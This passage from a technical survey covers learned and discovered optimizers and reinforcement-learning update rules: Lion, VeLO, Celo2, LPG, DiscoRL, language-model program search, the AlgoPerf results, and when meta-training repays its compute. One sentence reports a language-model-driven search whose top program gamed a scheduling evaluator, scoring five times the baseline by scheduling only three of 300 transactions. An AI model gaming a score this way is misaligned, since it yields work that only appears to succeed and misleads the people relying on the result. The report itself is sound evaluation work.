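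Lion clearly transferred to larger models. It remained stable and competitive on a model about 15 times larger than the size at which VeLO fell behind, and Google also used it in its search advertising system. It is much less certain that Lion is better than AdamW for language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey that lists Lion among the "discovered" alternatives, reports that AdamW was still the reference optimizer for large language models in 2026. It also cites benchmark studies which found that claimed improvements over AdamW can shrink with fairer tuning or at larger scale. Those findings concern new optimizers in general, but Lion's own results on the largest text collection are consistent with them.

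### Smaller searches since Lion

Newer searches have used much smaller tests. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolved rule that combines Lion's sign function with Adam's scaling, and presents this as independent evidence that signs are useful. But a search can pick the sign function only if its designers included it, and Lion was already well known by then. The evolved rule averages gradients over about 7 steps and squared gradients over about 16, both shorter than Adam's defaults. The practice runs lasted only 500 steps, which may explain the short averages, and the paper calls for tests on longer training.

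Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, point out how much the Lion search relied on AdamW. They started their own search without complete optimizers, but supplied the parts of known ones, such as Adam's two averages. The rules they found beat the best tuned hand-designed optimizer in 25 of 30 cases and reduced the error by 44% on average in those cases.

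This is weak evidence of a better optimizer. The networks were tiny and trained for only ten passes through the data, and each search scored its rules on the same task it produced them for. The baselines were also at a disadvantage, because the highest learning rate in the grid for Adam and AdamW was 0.0001, a tenth of Adam's usual default, which allows little progress in so short a run.

### Language models as proposers

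All these program searches make random changes, but in a newer kind of search, a language model writes the changes. The model gets a program and its score and proposes an improved version. An evaluator tests it, and the best programs go back to the model. FunSearch used this method to find new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve extended it to algorithms and hardware code.

A random mutation contains no information about which programs are likely to work, so everything AutoML-Zero discovered had to come from selection. A language model has learned from published papers and code, including AdamW, Lion and explanations of why they work, so it could probably write a good optimizer at the first attempt, before the outer loop has selected anything. People still supply the starting knowledge, as they did when they started the Lion search from AdamW, but it is now spread through the model's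 weights, where it is much harder to list or remove.

One way to measure what selection adds is to compare evolutionary search with asking the same model for many independent programs, without feedback, and keeping the best. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three search methods, using GPT-5 mini on three problems in running computer systems and two in geometry. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the model has to read earlier programs, while an independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000.

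Given the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three, which were all on one geometry problem. When the comparison ended, evolution was still improving and independent sampling had nearly stopped improving, so a longer search might show a larger benefit.

In the older searches, none of two million random programs matched AdamW, and random search failed on most AutoML-Zero problems. But independent samples from a language model often came close to the results of a full evolutionary search, so on those tasks most of the quality came from the language model's proposals.

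In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how such searches make progress by running 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, packing items into bins and finding equations, and collecting 72,000 candidate solutions. The best searches made frequent small improvements close to solutions that already worked. The novelty of a model's proposals did not predict the final result. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so stronger models may search differently. If the pattern holds for optimizers, a language model should be good at refining AdamW or Muon, but it's less clear that it would find a rule unlike anything in its training data.

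Neither study had a language model design an optimizer, so they are only indirect evidence about how well that would work. They do suggest how to test it. A fair test would compare the search with independent samples from the same model, using the same number of tokens for each, then try the winning rule on larger networks and longer training runs than the search used.

It would also have to check what the winning program does. One task in Oved and colleagues' study was to schedule 300 database transactions, and the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. After they excluded such programs, evolution's advantage on that task fell to between 2% and 4%.

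The compute these searches use is also hard to compare with that of the others. Forty runs of one method on one task used 194 million tokens on average. That figure excludes the compute used to train the language model and the human research the model learned from. AutoML-Zero's 1.2 million core-hours, by contrast, covers a search that started from empty programs.

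## Learned update rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network called the agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and learns from rewards instead of correct answers. A reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that led to it.

A human-designed algorithm therefore needs more than an optimizer. It usually trains the agent to predict future reward with a value function, and uses these predictions to judge actions before the rewards arrive. It often trains a prediction toward a later prediction instead of waiting for the outcome, a method called bootstrapping.

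VeLO and Celo2 left all of this in place and replaced only Adam. On reinforcement learning, VeLO did badly and Celo2 roughly matched AdamW. Another line of research keeps an ordinary optimizer to apply the gradients to the weights, and instead uses the outer loop to learn what the agent should predict and how the agent's outputs should change.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, meta-trained a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). In each situation $s$, the agent gives out its action probabilities $\pi$ and a list of 30 numbers, $y$, which add up to 1 and have no assigned meaning. The rule is a recurrent network that reads 20 steps of play backwards. At each step it takes in the reward, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, the agent's $y$ now and one step later, and a constant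 that sets how much later rewards count. It gives out a number $\hat\pi$ for the action and a target $\hat y$ for the prediction. The agent's weights then move in the direction

$$\Delta w \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat\pi\,\nabla_w \log \pi(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_w D_{\text{KL}}\big(y(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

The first term makes action $a$ more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the second term moves $y$ toward its target. The rule doesn't take the screen image or the list of possible actions as input, so it can run in any environment, much as a rule applied to each weight separately can run on any network.

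The 15 practice environments were toy problems, either grids with objects to collect or chains in which the first action determines a reward at the end. A chain can be 50 steps long, so the 20-step stretch that contains the first action may not contain the reward. The rule can still credit the action if the agent's $y$ at the end of the stretch already predicts the reward. Oh and colleagues had not designed the rule to use $y$ this way, but they found that $y$ came to encode future reward. They could recover the true value of each grid position from $y$ alone almost as accurately as from a conventional value function. When they replaced $y$ with a human-designed value function, the rule did much worse on the practice problems.

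The outer loop ran 960 agents in parallel. After every five updates, it backpropagated through those updates to estimate how changing the rule would have changed the agents' rewards. Games aren't differentiable, so this step also needed a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it used A2C, a standard human-designed one. Because A2C includes a value function, the search relied on a human-designed value function even though the finished rule doesn't use one.

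Agents trained with LPG beat human scores on 14 of the 57 games in the Atari benchmark. LPG did worse than A2C overall but better on a few games. The rule was learned on grids and chains, which are very different from Atari games, but the team used two of the Atari games to choose the rule and its settings, and added a small hand-written correction that helped on Atari.

### A formula read off a learned rule

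Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched a much smaller space by keeping PPO and replacing only the part that limits how far one update can change the agent. PPO uses the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one, and the advantage $A$, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. The incentive to make a good action more likely stops once $r$ rises above a limit such as 1.2, and the incentive to make a bad action less likely stops once $r$ falls below a limit such as 0.8.

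The team put a small network in place of these limits and meta-trained it with evolution strategies on a single task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They then studied the learned function, picked out its two main features and wrote a formula with the same features. The agent maximizes $rA - f(r,A)$, where

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\;(r-1)A - 2\tanh\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\big) & A \ge 0 \\[4pt] \max\big(0,\;A\log r - 0.6\tanh\frac{A\log r}{0.6}\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

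For an action with an advantage of 1, the incentive to raise its probability fades gradually. At three times the old probability, the incentive is still 42% of its original strength, whereas PPO's would be zero. For an action with an advantage of $-1$, the incentive to lower its probability reverses once the probability falls below about 56% of its old value, so agents keep trying actions that have looked bad so far.

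Both the learned network and the formula beat PPO on most of the robot tasks tested, using settings that people had chosen for PPO. Lu and colleagues also tried to learn the function without starting near PPO. That search ran for two days on 350 TPU chips, while the search that started near PPO ran for two days on four GPUs. The result was much worse, although it was still improving. As with Lion, the search did best when it started from a good algorithm designed by people.

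### How DiscoRL works

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a much larger successor to LPG, which the Google DeepMind team published in *Nature*. DiscoRL's learned rule is a neural network that works like a teacher, the name Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, uses for it. Discovery repeats four steps:

1. Hundreds of agents play, each in its own environment, and record their actions, rewards and predictions.
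2. The teacher takes in these records and produces targets for each agent's action probabilities and predictions.
3. An ordinary optimizer moves the agents' outputs toward the targets.
4. The outer loop measures how well the updated agents play, differentiates through their updates, and adjusts the teacher.

The gradient in the last step is called the meta-gradient. The teacher starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. After discovery, the teacher's weights stay fixed, and people can use it to train new agents from scratch.

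Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, writes one update in a form that separates the learned part from the ordinary optimizer. With $\phi$ for the teacher's parameters and $w$ for the agent's weights, it is

$$(u_t,\, h_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}) = U(\tau_t,\, h_t,\, z_t;\, \phi), \qquad w_{t+1} = \text{Opt}(w_t, u_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the agent's recent experience and predictions, and $u_t$ is the update that goes to the optimizer. The teacher's memory $h_t$ persists through the agent's whole lifetime, and $z_t$ holds moving averages and similar stored quantities.

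As in LPG, the agent makes predictions without an assigned meaning. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions came to signal things such as upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be. But the designers also gave the agent a conventional value function, which LPG did not have, so people supplied one of the main ideas of reinforcement learning and the search added to it.

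### Results and the effect of variety

The team discovered two versions of the rule.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments used for discovery | 57 Atari games | The same 57, plus 46 from ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
| Benchmarks not used for discovery | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen games generate new levels at random, and DMLab-30 consists of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

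*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of notes on the *Nature* paper, reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on the Atari benchmark, higher than any earlier human-designed rule. The score averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate. If it uses the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The outer loop trained on these same games, so the score doesn't measure transfer to new tasks.

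Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several other difficult benchmarks, and performed well in unfamiliar environments with very different observations and actions. It also worked for agents with many more weights, and much more training data, than those used in discovery. VeLO, by contrast, fell behind on large networks. One likely reason for the difference is that DiscoRL leaves the size of each weight change to Adam, which uses a learning rate that people set.

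Performance rose with the number, variety and complexity of the practice environments, and with the total amount of experience. Disco103 practiced on both more environments and more varied ones than Disco57, so comparing the two doesn't show which mattered more. The comparison is slightly cleaner for LPG, which beat humans on more Atari games as the team added toy environments. The chains with delayed rewards helped especially, although they are extremely simple, so adding a new kind of difficulty seems to have helped more than adding another grid world. Metz and colleagues had seen the opposite effect with their unsupervised rule, which got worse on text after longer practice on images alone.

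### What discovery cost

Gaspard gives the compute for Disco103 as 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so this is 1,024 chips, and

$$1{,}024 \times 60 = 61{,}440 \text{ chip-hours} \approx 84 \text{ chip-months}$$

Counting each core as a chip would double the figure. VeLO took about 48 times as many chip-months as Disco103, and the search for Lion took slightly more than Disco103. At the speed that Patterson and colleagues measured for an ordinary Transformer on this chip, the Disco103 run would be about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 4% of GPT-3's training. The true number is probably lower, because small agents and game simulations use the chip less efficiently than a Transformer does.

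| Rule | Hardware | Chip-hours | Chip-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 16 TPU v2 cores for 24 hours | 192 | 0.26 |
| Lu and colleagues, starting near PPO | 4 V100 GPUs for 2 days | 192 | 0.26 |
| Lu and colleagues, from scratch | 350 TPU v4i chips for 2 days | 16,800 | 23 |
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours | 61,440 | 84 |

The table compares only the hardware time of the final runs. Training LPG took about 10 billion steps in its toy environments. Disco57 reached its best rule after about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or 34 billion in total, and those steps took far more computation because the agents learned from images.

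### Disco103 on small agents

In November 2026, Gaspard tested Disco103 on agents with two layers of 64 units, much smaller than those used in discovery. The agents trained for 4 million steps each on two simple control problems and four Atari games, where they received the contents of the console's memory instead of pictures. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction.

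| Task | Untrained teacher | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

DQN won four of the six tasks. Disco103 learned almost nothing on Breakout, even though Breakout and the other three Atari games were among its 57 practice games. The test differed from discovery in the kind of agent, its inputs and the length of training, which was 20 to 200 million steps in discovery. Disco103's success with larger agents therefore doesn't carry over reliably to much smaller ones. The test used only five agents per task, and Disco103 ran at a single learning rate, so tuning might narrow the gap.

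Two months earlier, Luo had compared the same rule with standard algorithms on other small games, and the results were less one-sided. Disco103 scored 0.94 on a continuous ball-catching game, where DQN scored 0.77, but on a tracking task DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 only 0.73. On puzzles that require long exploration before any reward appears, Disco103 solved puzzles up to the same maximum depth as DQN and A2C.

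In one of these tests, the result depended on how much past experience the DQN baseline stored. After Luo reversed the controls of the catching game, Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN, but the two had different amounts of storage, and much of the experience DQN was learning from came from before the change. When Luo gave both the same amount of storage, DQN did slightly better.

Luo also found that the teacher's learned memory made learning less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Disco103 could still learn the catching game when all rewards were multiplied by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, Disco103 could learn the game only with factors from 1 to 1,000.

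### A rule learned from random games

The DiscoRL results suggest that more environments help, but people had to design all 103 of them. Gaspard's main experiment replaced them with random neural networks. In each generated game, the state is a list of 32 numbers, and one random network determines how the four possible actions change it. The reward is

$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1})$$

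The first term is a penalty of one half whenever the agent's action differs from the one a second random network chooses. The second term is a third random network's score for the next state. Gaspard kept only games in which a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple fixed patterns of actions, then chose 16 of them, so a human-designed algorithm helped select the practice games.

Discovery started from a random teacher and took about 616 GPU-hours on eight A5000 GPUs. It used 225 million steps of play, about 1/150 as many as the discovery of Disco57. The resulting rule beat the untrained teacher on all 26 games tested, including the six in the table above. On four generated games held out from discovery, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN.

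Transfer to the human-designed games was weaker. The rule closed 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained teacher's score and DQN's, with an average of 43%. It scored below Disco103 on five of the six games. Results varied a lot between agents. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN's average, and the other two did worse than with the untrained teacher.

The practice games contained no balls, spaceships or mazes, so even this partial success is evidence that a search can find something general about learning from reward. But the evidence comes from a single discovery run, and DQN needed no discovery. All the generated games gave a reward at every step and lasted exactly 128 steps, so the rule got little training on long-delayed rewards. Gaspard leaves open whether more varied games or longer discovery would close the gap.

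### Cooperating partners

Every environment used to discover Disco103 had a single learner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested it in settings where two or more agents learn together, so that each agent's progress changes the problem the others face. The main baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In a first set of simple movement games, Disco103 had a lower average return than MAPPO in all 24 comparisons.

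In a navigation task, agents had to reach separate goals at the same time. Disco103 was far behind MAPPO after 131,000 steps but slightly ahead after 1.05 million, with an average return of 1.83 compared with 1.74. However, the return includes partial progress, and Disco103's teams finished the task in 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO's.

*Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, gave the most surprising numbers.

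| | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the partner it trained with | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Return with unfamiliar partners | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Change from the untrained agent, with unfamiliar partners | −3.4 | −9.8 |
| Time spent colliding with or blocking unfamiliar partners | 13% | 28% |

In Luo and Li's experiments, the agents trained with Disco103 and MAPPO both did worse with unfamiliar partners than they had before training. Some of these partners were programs that could cook well alone, and an untrained agent mostly interfered with them less. Luo and Li emphasize that the trained Disco103 agent scored more than three times as much as the MAPPO agent with unfamiliar partners. That difference probably reflects how little the Disco103 agent had learned to do, so it is poor evidence that the rule teaches cooperation.

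### Ways of searching for a rule

The systems above used different methods to find their rules, so it is hard to tell how much each method contributed. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compares several methods on the same learned components, including LPG, OPEN (a learned optimizer designed for reinforcement learning), and the learned part of PPO from Lu and colleagues. One of the methods is a language-model search in which OpenAI's o3-mini proposes candidates.

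| Method | Extra practice runs | Meta-training time | Transfer to new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network directly | Many | Slow | Uneven, with some overfitting |
| Copy that network into one of the same size | None | Slow | Sometimes slightly better than the original |
| Copy it into a smaller network | None | Medium | Mixed |
| Fit a formula to it | None | Medium to slow | Rarely better; failed with many inputs |
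| Ask a language model for programs | Few | Fast | Often best with few, familiar inputs |

The language model's replacement for the learned part of PPO did worst on the practice tasks but best on new ones. It resembled PPO, its starting point, which already works on a wide range of tasks. For a simple optimizer with eight inputs, the language model did best on both practice and new tasks. It failed badly on a version of OPEN with about 20 inputs. For another version of OPEN, its best program was very close to Adam, and later attempts to use the extra inputs made results worse. The comparison left out the language model for LPG because LPG had no suitable human-designed starting point.

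Much of this transfer, which took little compute, therefore came from the human-designed algorithm that the search started from. The language model's optimizers also had a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment. Each search ran only once, and o3-mini is an old model, so the failures with many inputs may not recur in repeated searches or with a newer model.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite five parts of complete reinforcement-learning programs. It reduced compute by giving most candidates a short trial and only the best a full training run. A search over 230 programs took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 if every program had trained fully. Each search targeted one task, although the paper reports that some of the programs also worked on other tasks.

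The evolved programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, an algorithm for controlling robots, the median gain was 39.8% when the search started from the team's own implementation, but only 2.6% when it started from strong open-source versions. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the search raised the team's version from 5,094 points to 9,054, while the open-source version scored 11,002 before any search. Li and colleagues used the same three training runs to choose each winner from up to five finalists and to report its score, so the smallest gains are uncertain.

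## When a learned optimizer repays its training cost

Meta-training uses compute before the learned optimizer saves any. Meta-training on a single task can produce an extremely good optimizer for that task, but Metz and colleagues point out that this takes too much total compute for most uses. They therefore trained VeLO on many tasks, to spread the compute over all the networks that people later train with it.

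### The break-even formula

Suppose a training run takes $C$ chip-hours with the optimizer someone would otherwise use. The learned optimizer reaches the same loss with a fraction $s$ fewer steps, but each step takes $k$ times as long. If meta-training took $M$ chip-hours, the number of runs that repays it is

$$N = \frac{M}{C\,\big[\,1-(1-s)\,k\,\big]}$$

The part in square brackets is the net saving per run. If it is zero or negative, the rule never repays its cost, however small $M$ is.

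The table below shows how much ordinary training the rule has to replace before the savings offset its own training. It assumes that steps take equally long with both optimizers ($k = 1$).

| Steps saved | Rule that took 4,000 TPU-months | Rule that took 4.5 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,000 TPU-months | 9 GPU-hours |
| 10% | 40,000 TPU-months | 45 GPU-hours |
| None | Never | Never |

The number of runs needed to save as much compute as meta-training used depends on the size of each run. VeLO's meta-training took about 2.9 million chip-hours. With runs of one chip-hour each, it would take 5.8 million runs to save that much if VeLO cut the compute for each run by 50%, and 29 million if it cut it by 10%. With runs the size of GPT-3's, at roughly 1,300 TPU-months each, it would take 7 runs at 50% and 31 at 10%.

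Larger training runs would recover the compute used to train VeLO sooner, but VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers above about 500 million weights. A language model of that size, trained on the common ratio of 20 tokens per weight, takes about 90 hours on one TPU v4. Recovering the compute would take about 65,000 such runs if VeLO cut the time for each by 50%, or 330,000 if it cut the time by 10%.

Celo2 could save the 4.5 GPU-hours used to meta-train it within a single medium-sized run. Whether a rule with so little meta-training saves compute overall depends almost entirely on $s$ and $k$. The same is true for anyone who downloads VeLO, because Google has already done the meta-training and released the weights.

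### Time per step

Metz and colleagues timed VeLO on sets of three square matrices and modeled the time per step as a fixed time plus a time per weight. VeLO took 1.58 nanoseconds per weight, about 46 times SGD's 0.034. VeLO's fixed time was about 2.6 times SGD's and made up most of VeLO's step time below about a million weights.

The optimizer's update is usually a small part of a training step, since computing the gradient takes much longer. Metz and colleagues estimated what VeLO would add to the training of PaLM, which has 540 billion weights spread over 3,072 chips in each of two groups:

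$$\frac{540\times 10^9}{3{,}072} \approx 1.76\times 10^8 \text{ weights per chip}, \qquad 1.76\times 10^8 \times 1.58\times 10^{-9}\ \text{s} \approx 0.28\ \text{s}$$

A PaLM step took 17.6 seconds, so VeLO would add 1.6% to the step time, which the paper rounds to 2%. The overhead could be lower, because the team timed VeLO on an older chip than the one that trained PaLM.

The estimate assumes that each chip updates only its own share of the weights. PaLM's training divided each copy of the model among 12 chips. If every group of 12 had updated its whole copy separately, each chip would have handled 45 billion weights, and VeLO's update would have taken 71 seconds, four times as long as the whole training step. Many training programs do duplicate this work on every chip. In practice, Metz and colleagues found overheads from almost nothing to twice the time of training itself. An overhead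 that doubles the length of each step cancels a 50% saving in steps.

Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long to run as Adam because of orthogonalization, according to Moudgil and colleagues. Accounting for this overhead ($k = 1.3$) changes Celo2's results considerably.

| Steps saved | Change in running time | Ordinary training that repays 4.5 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% shorter | 13 GPU-hours |
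| 10% | 17% longer | Never |
| None | 30% longer | Never |

At this speed, Celo2 has to save 23% of the steps just to break even with Adam.

Orthogonalization time varies widely with the model and the software. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues timed Muon on small models with a standard single-GPU implementation. Muon took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW, and training with Muon processed less than half as much data per second as training with AdamW. Their language models had at most 34 million weights and used only 4,096 tokens per step, so there was little gradient computation relative to the optimizer's work. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), by contrast, Muon's steps are only about 15% longer than AdamW's on models with 124 to 760 million weights.

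### Memory

Adam stores three numbers per weight, including the weight itself, and Celo2 stores about five. For mixed-precision training, Ranganath counts up to 16 bytes per weight for AdamW: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two running averages. Celo2 keeps four averages, so the same count gives about 24 bytes. Muon keeps one, which gives 12.

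For a model with 70 billion weights, that comes to 840 gigabytes with Muon, 1,120 with AdamW and 1,680 with Celo2. This data alone would fill 11, 14 and 21 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The break-even formula leaves out this memory use, which may force a user to rent more chips or use smaller batches.

### The saving depends on the opponent

On small tasks, VeLO typically needs about 75% fewer steps than Adam with a constant learning rate, a speedup of about 4. Its median speedup over the stronger reference is 2.18, which is 54% fewer steps. VeLO saved no steps on the translation workload compared with Adam tuned over 100 trials.

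*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* shows how much a weak baseline can inflate such figures. Several earlier papers compared their optimizers with AdamW at the settings from the GPT-3 paper. For a model with about 100 million weights, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. An optimizer no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have seemed to save half the steps.

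The benchmark compared eleven optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, the team changed one setting at a time until no further change helped. They did this at the smaller sizes and used the results to predict good settings for the largest. They measured speedup by calculating how much more data tuned AdamW would need to reach the same final loss.

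| Model size | Speedup of the best optimizers over tuned AdamW | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million weights | up to 1.4 | 29% |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3 | 23% |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 | 9% |

The fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, treat the weights as matrices. SOAP rotates each gradient matrix into more convenient coordinates, then runs an Adam-like update. At 1.2 billion weights, the lower loss no longer led to better scores on practical tests, with Muon averaging 66.98 and AdamW 67.15. The team extrapolates that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with 20 tokens per weight.

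Lion, the rule found by evolving programs, was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but it did worse relative to AdamW as models grew. Its best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so testing both at the same value would have been unfair to one of them.

Larger tests in 2026 were more favourable to Muon. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion weights at NVIDIA. The largest uses only 8 billion of its weights for any one token. After a trillion tokens, it reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, even though Muon used batches twice as large, which usually makes each token less useful. The Muon version averaged 63.5 on coding tests, against 59.0 for the AdamW version, but scored lower on mathematics, 80.8 against 84.0.

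These results make it unlikely that Muon's advantage disappears in large models. But they don't give a reliable figure for $s$, because Khona and colleagues matched the size of the updates across optimizers instead of tuning each one separately. The predicted loss at 7 billion weights also applied to fairly short training, and the same benchmark found that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers grew with more data. One of NVIDIA's models trained on 100 tokens per weight, five times the ratio in the prediction.

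Muon is the strongest baseline for Celo2. The two nearly tied on a model with 124 million weights, and Muon reached a lower loss at 1.3 billion. If Celo2 roughly matches Muon's speedups over tuned AdamW, its effect on running time depends on how fast the orthogonalization runs.

| Speedup in steps over tuned AdamW | Steps 30% longer | Steps 15% longer | Steps 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | No change | 12% shorter | 15% shorter |
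| 1.1 | 18% longer | 5% longer | No change |

Muon would give the same savings without meta-training and with less memory. Meta-training Celo2 may therefore be worthwhile if the alternative is AdamW, but the evidence doesn't yet support it over Muon on large language models. The evidence is slightly better for the version meta-trained with ELO, which beat Muon on the two smaller language models.

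### Savings from not tuning

VeLO can also save compute by replacing tuning runs. Someone who tries 15 learning rates on a one-hour task uses 15 chip-hours, while a single VeLO run of the same length uses one. At 14 chip-hours saved per task, the savings would equal the compute used to meta-train VeLO after about 210,000 tasks. For someone who would otherwise try 1,000 settings per task, it would take about 2,900 tasks.

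Few people need that much tuning. Akhtar and colleagues took 23 candidate settings for each optimizer and calculated how much worse the result would be if a user tried only a few at random. With five tries, AdamW's average loss over the run was within 0.42% of the best candidate's, and Muon's was within 1.69%. With one try, the gaps were 7.5% and 13.7%. If five tries are enough, VeLO saves four hours per task and would have to be used on 730,000 tasks to save as much time as its training took. Celo2 doesn't save this tuning, because its user still has to find a learning rate.

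### The AlgoPerf competition

AlgoPerf measures the time to reach a fixed validation target on eight workloads, using the same hardware. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analyse its first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. One contest allowed each entry five settings per workload, and the other allowed no outside tuning but gave entries three times as long to finish.

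Distributed Shampoo won the contest with tuning. It is a hand-designed optimizer that, like SOAP, keeps statistics about the rows and columns of each gradient matrix. It trained networks about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW with a learning-rate schedule, and MLCommons announced a $25,000 prize for it. Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of AdamW that doesn't need a decaying learning rate, won the contest without tuning. It was the only entry to beat that contest's baseline, and was about 8% faster.

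A learned optimizer did enter the contest without tuning. Abhinav Moudgil, the lead author of Celo and Celo2, submitted two versions of a rule meta-trained on small tasks, Sinv6 and Sinv6 75. Sinv6 75 gave the rule a run length equal to 75% of the number of steps, as Rezk and colleagues had done with VeLO. The two versions came fourth and fifth of six, with Sinv6 75 scoring 0.14 and Sinv6 scoring 0.09, compared with 0.82 for the baseline.

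The table gives training times as a share of the time allowed in the contest with tuning.

| Workload | Baseline | Schedule-Free AdamW | Learned optimizer, better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising clicks | 0.75 | 0.75 | Error |
| MRI scans | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | Missed target | Missed target | Missed target |
| Vision Transformer | 0.95 | 0.68 | Missed target |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.94 | 0.97 | Missed target |
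| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.88 | 2.21 |
| Molecules | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.35 |
| Translation | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.82 |

When the learned optimizer reached the target, it took 2 to 3.4 times as long as the baseline. This makes $s$ negative, so no number of such runs can make up for the meta-training. The competition predates Celo2, so it doesn't show how Celo2 would have done.

The competition also weakens the argument that learned optimizers are worth using because they need no tuning, since a hand-designed optimizer can offer the same benefit. On the seven workloads that both completed, Schedule-Free AdamW with one fixed configuration was about 10% faster than the baseline, which could choose from five.

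Testing at this standard takes far more compute than training a small learned optimizer. Scoring one entry without tuning took about 1,850 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or 14,800 GPU-hours. That is over 3,000 times the GPU-hours used to meta-train Celo2, though on older GPUs. If a developer counts one such evaluation as part of $M$, a learned optimizer with a 10% net saving has to replace 148,000 GPU-hours of ordinary training to save as much compute as the evaluation used.

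### Use in large training runs

AdamW is still the usual optimizer for training large language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* names one notable exception, the language model Kimi K2, whose developers used a variant of Muon. Lion, an update rule found through a search, has reached commercial use at Google.

There is much less evidence that learned neural-network rules repay their training cost. Moudgil and colleagues write that such optimizers have seen "limited practical adoption", and neither they nor Metz and colleagues report a production language model trained with one.

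Occasional failures in large runs can also cancel out the savings. If a learned optimizer saves 10% of the compute in each run, but one run in ten diverges near the end and has to start again, the average compute per finished model is the same as before. A developer would want evidence of reliability on many large runs before switching, and collecting it takes a lot of compute. Moudgil and colleagues made stability their main aim for Celo2, ahead of speed.

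### The systems compared

The table below lists costs in their original units. Even GPU-hours are only roughly comparable, because the GPUs differ in speed and small tasks leave them partly idle. The other costs come from different hardware and different kinds of work, so their ratios would not show which search was more efficient. All the figures exclude most failed attempts and the work of designing the systems.

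| System | Meta-training or search cost | Largest successful transfer | Strongest baseline it beat | Cost comparable with Celo2's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | Game-playing Transformer with 200 million weights | Best of 1,000 NAdamW trials, on over 85% of 83 small tasks | No: mixed TPUs, mostly idle |
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | Medium-sized tasks | Tuned hand-designed optimizers | Roughly |
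| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | Language model with 1.3 billion weights | Tuned AdamW | – |
| Celo2 with ELO | 6.4 GPU-hours | Language model with 1.3 billion weights | Muon, up to 124 million weights | Roughly |
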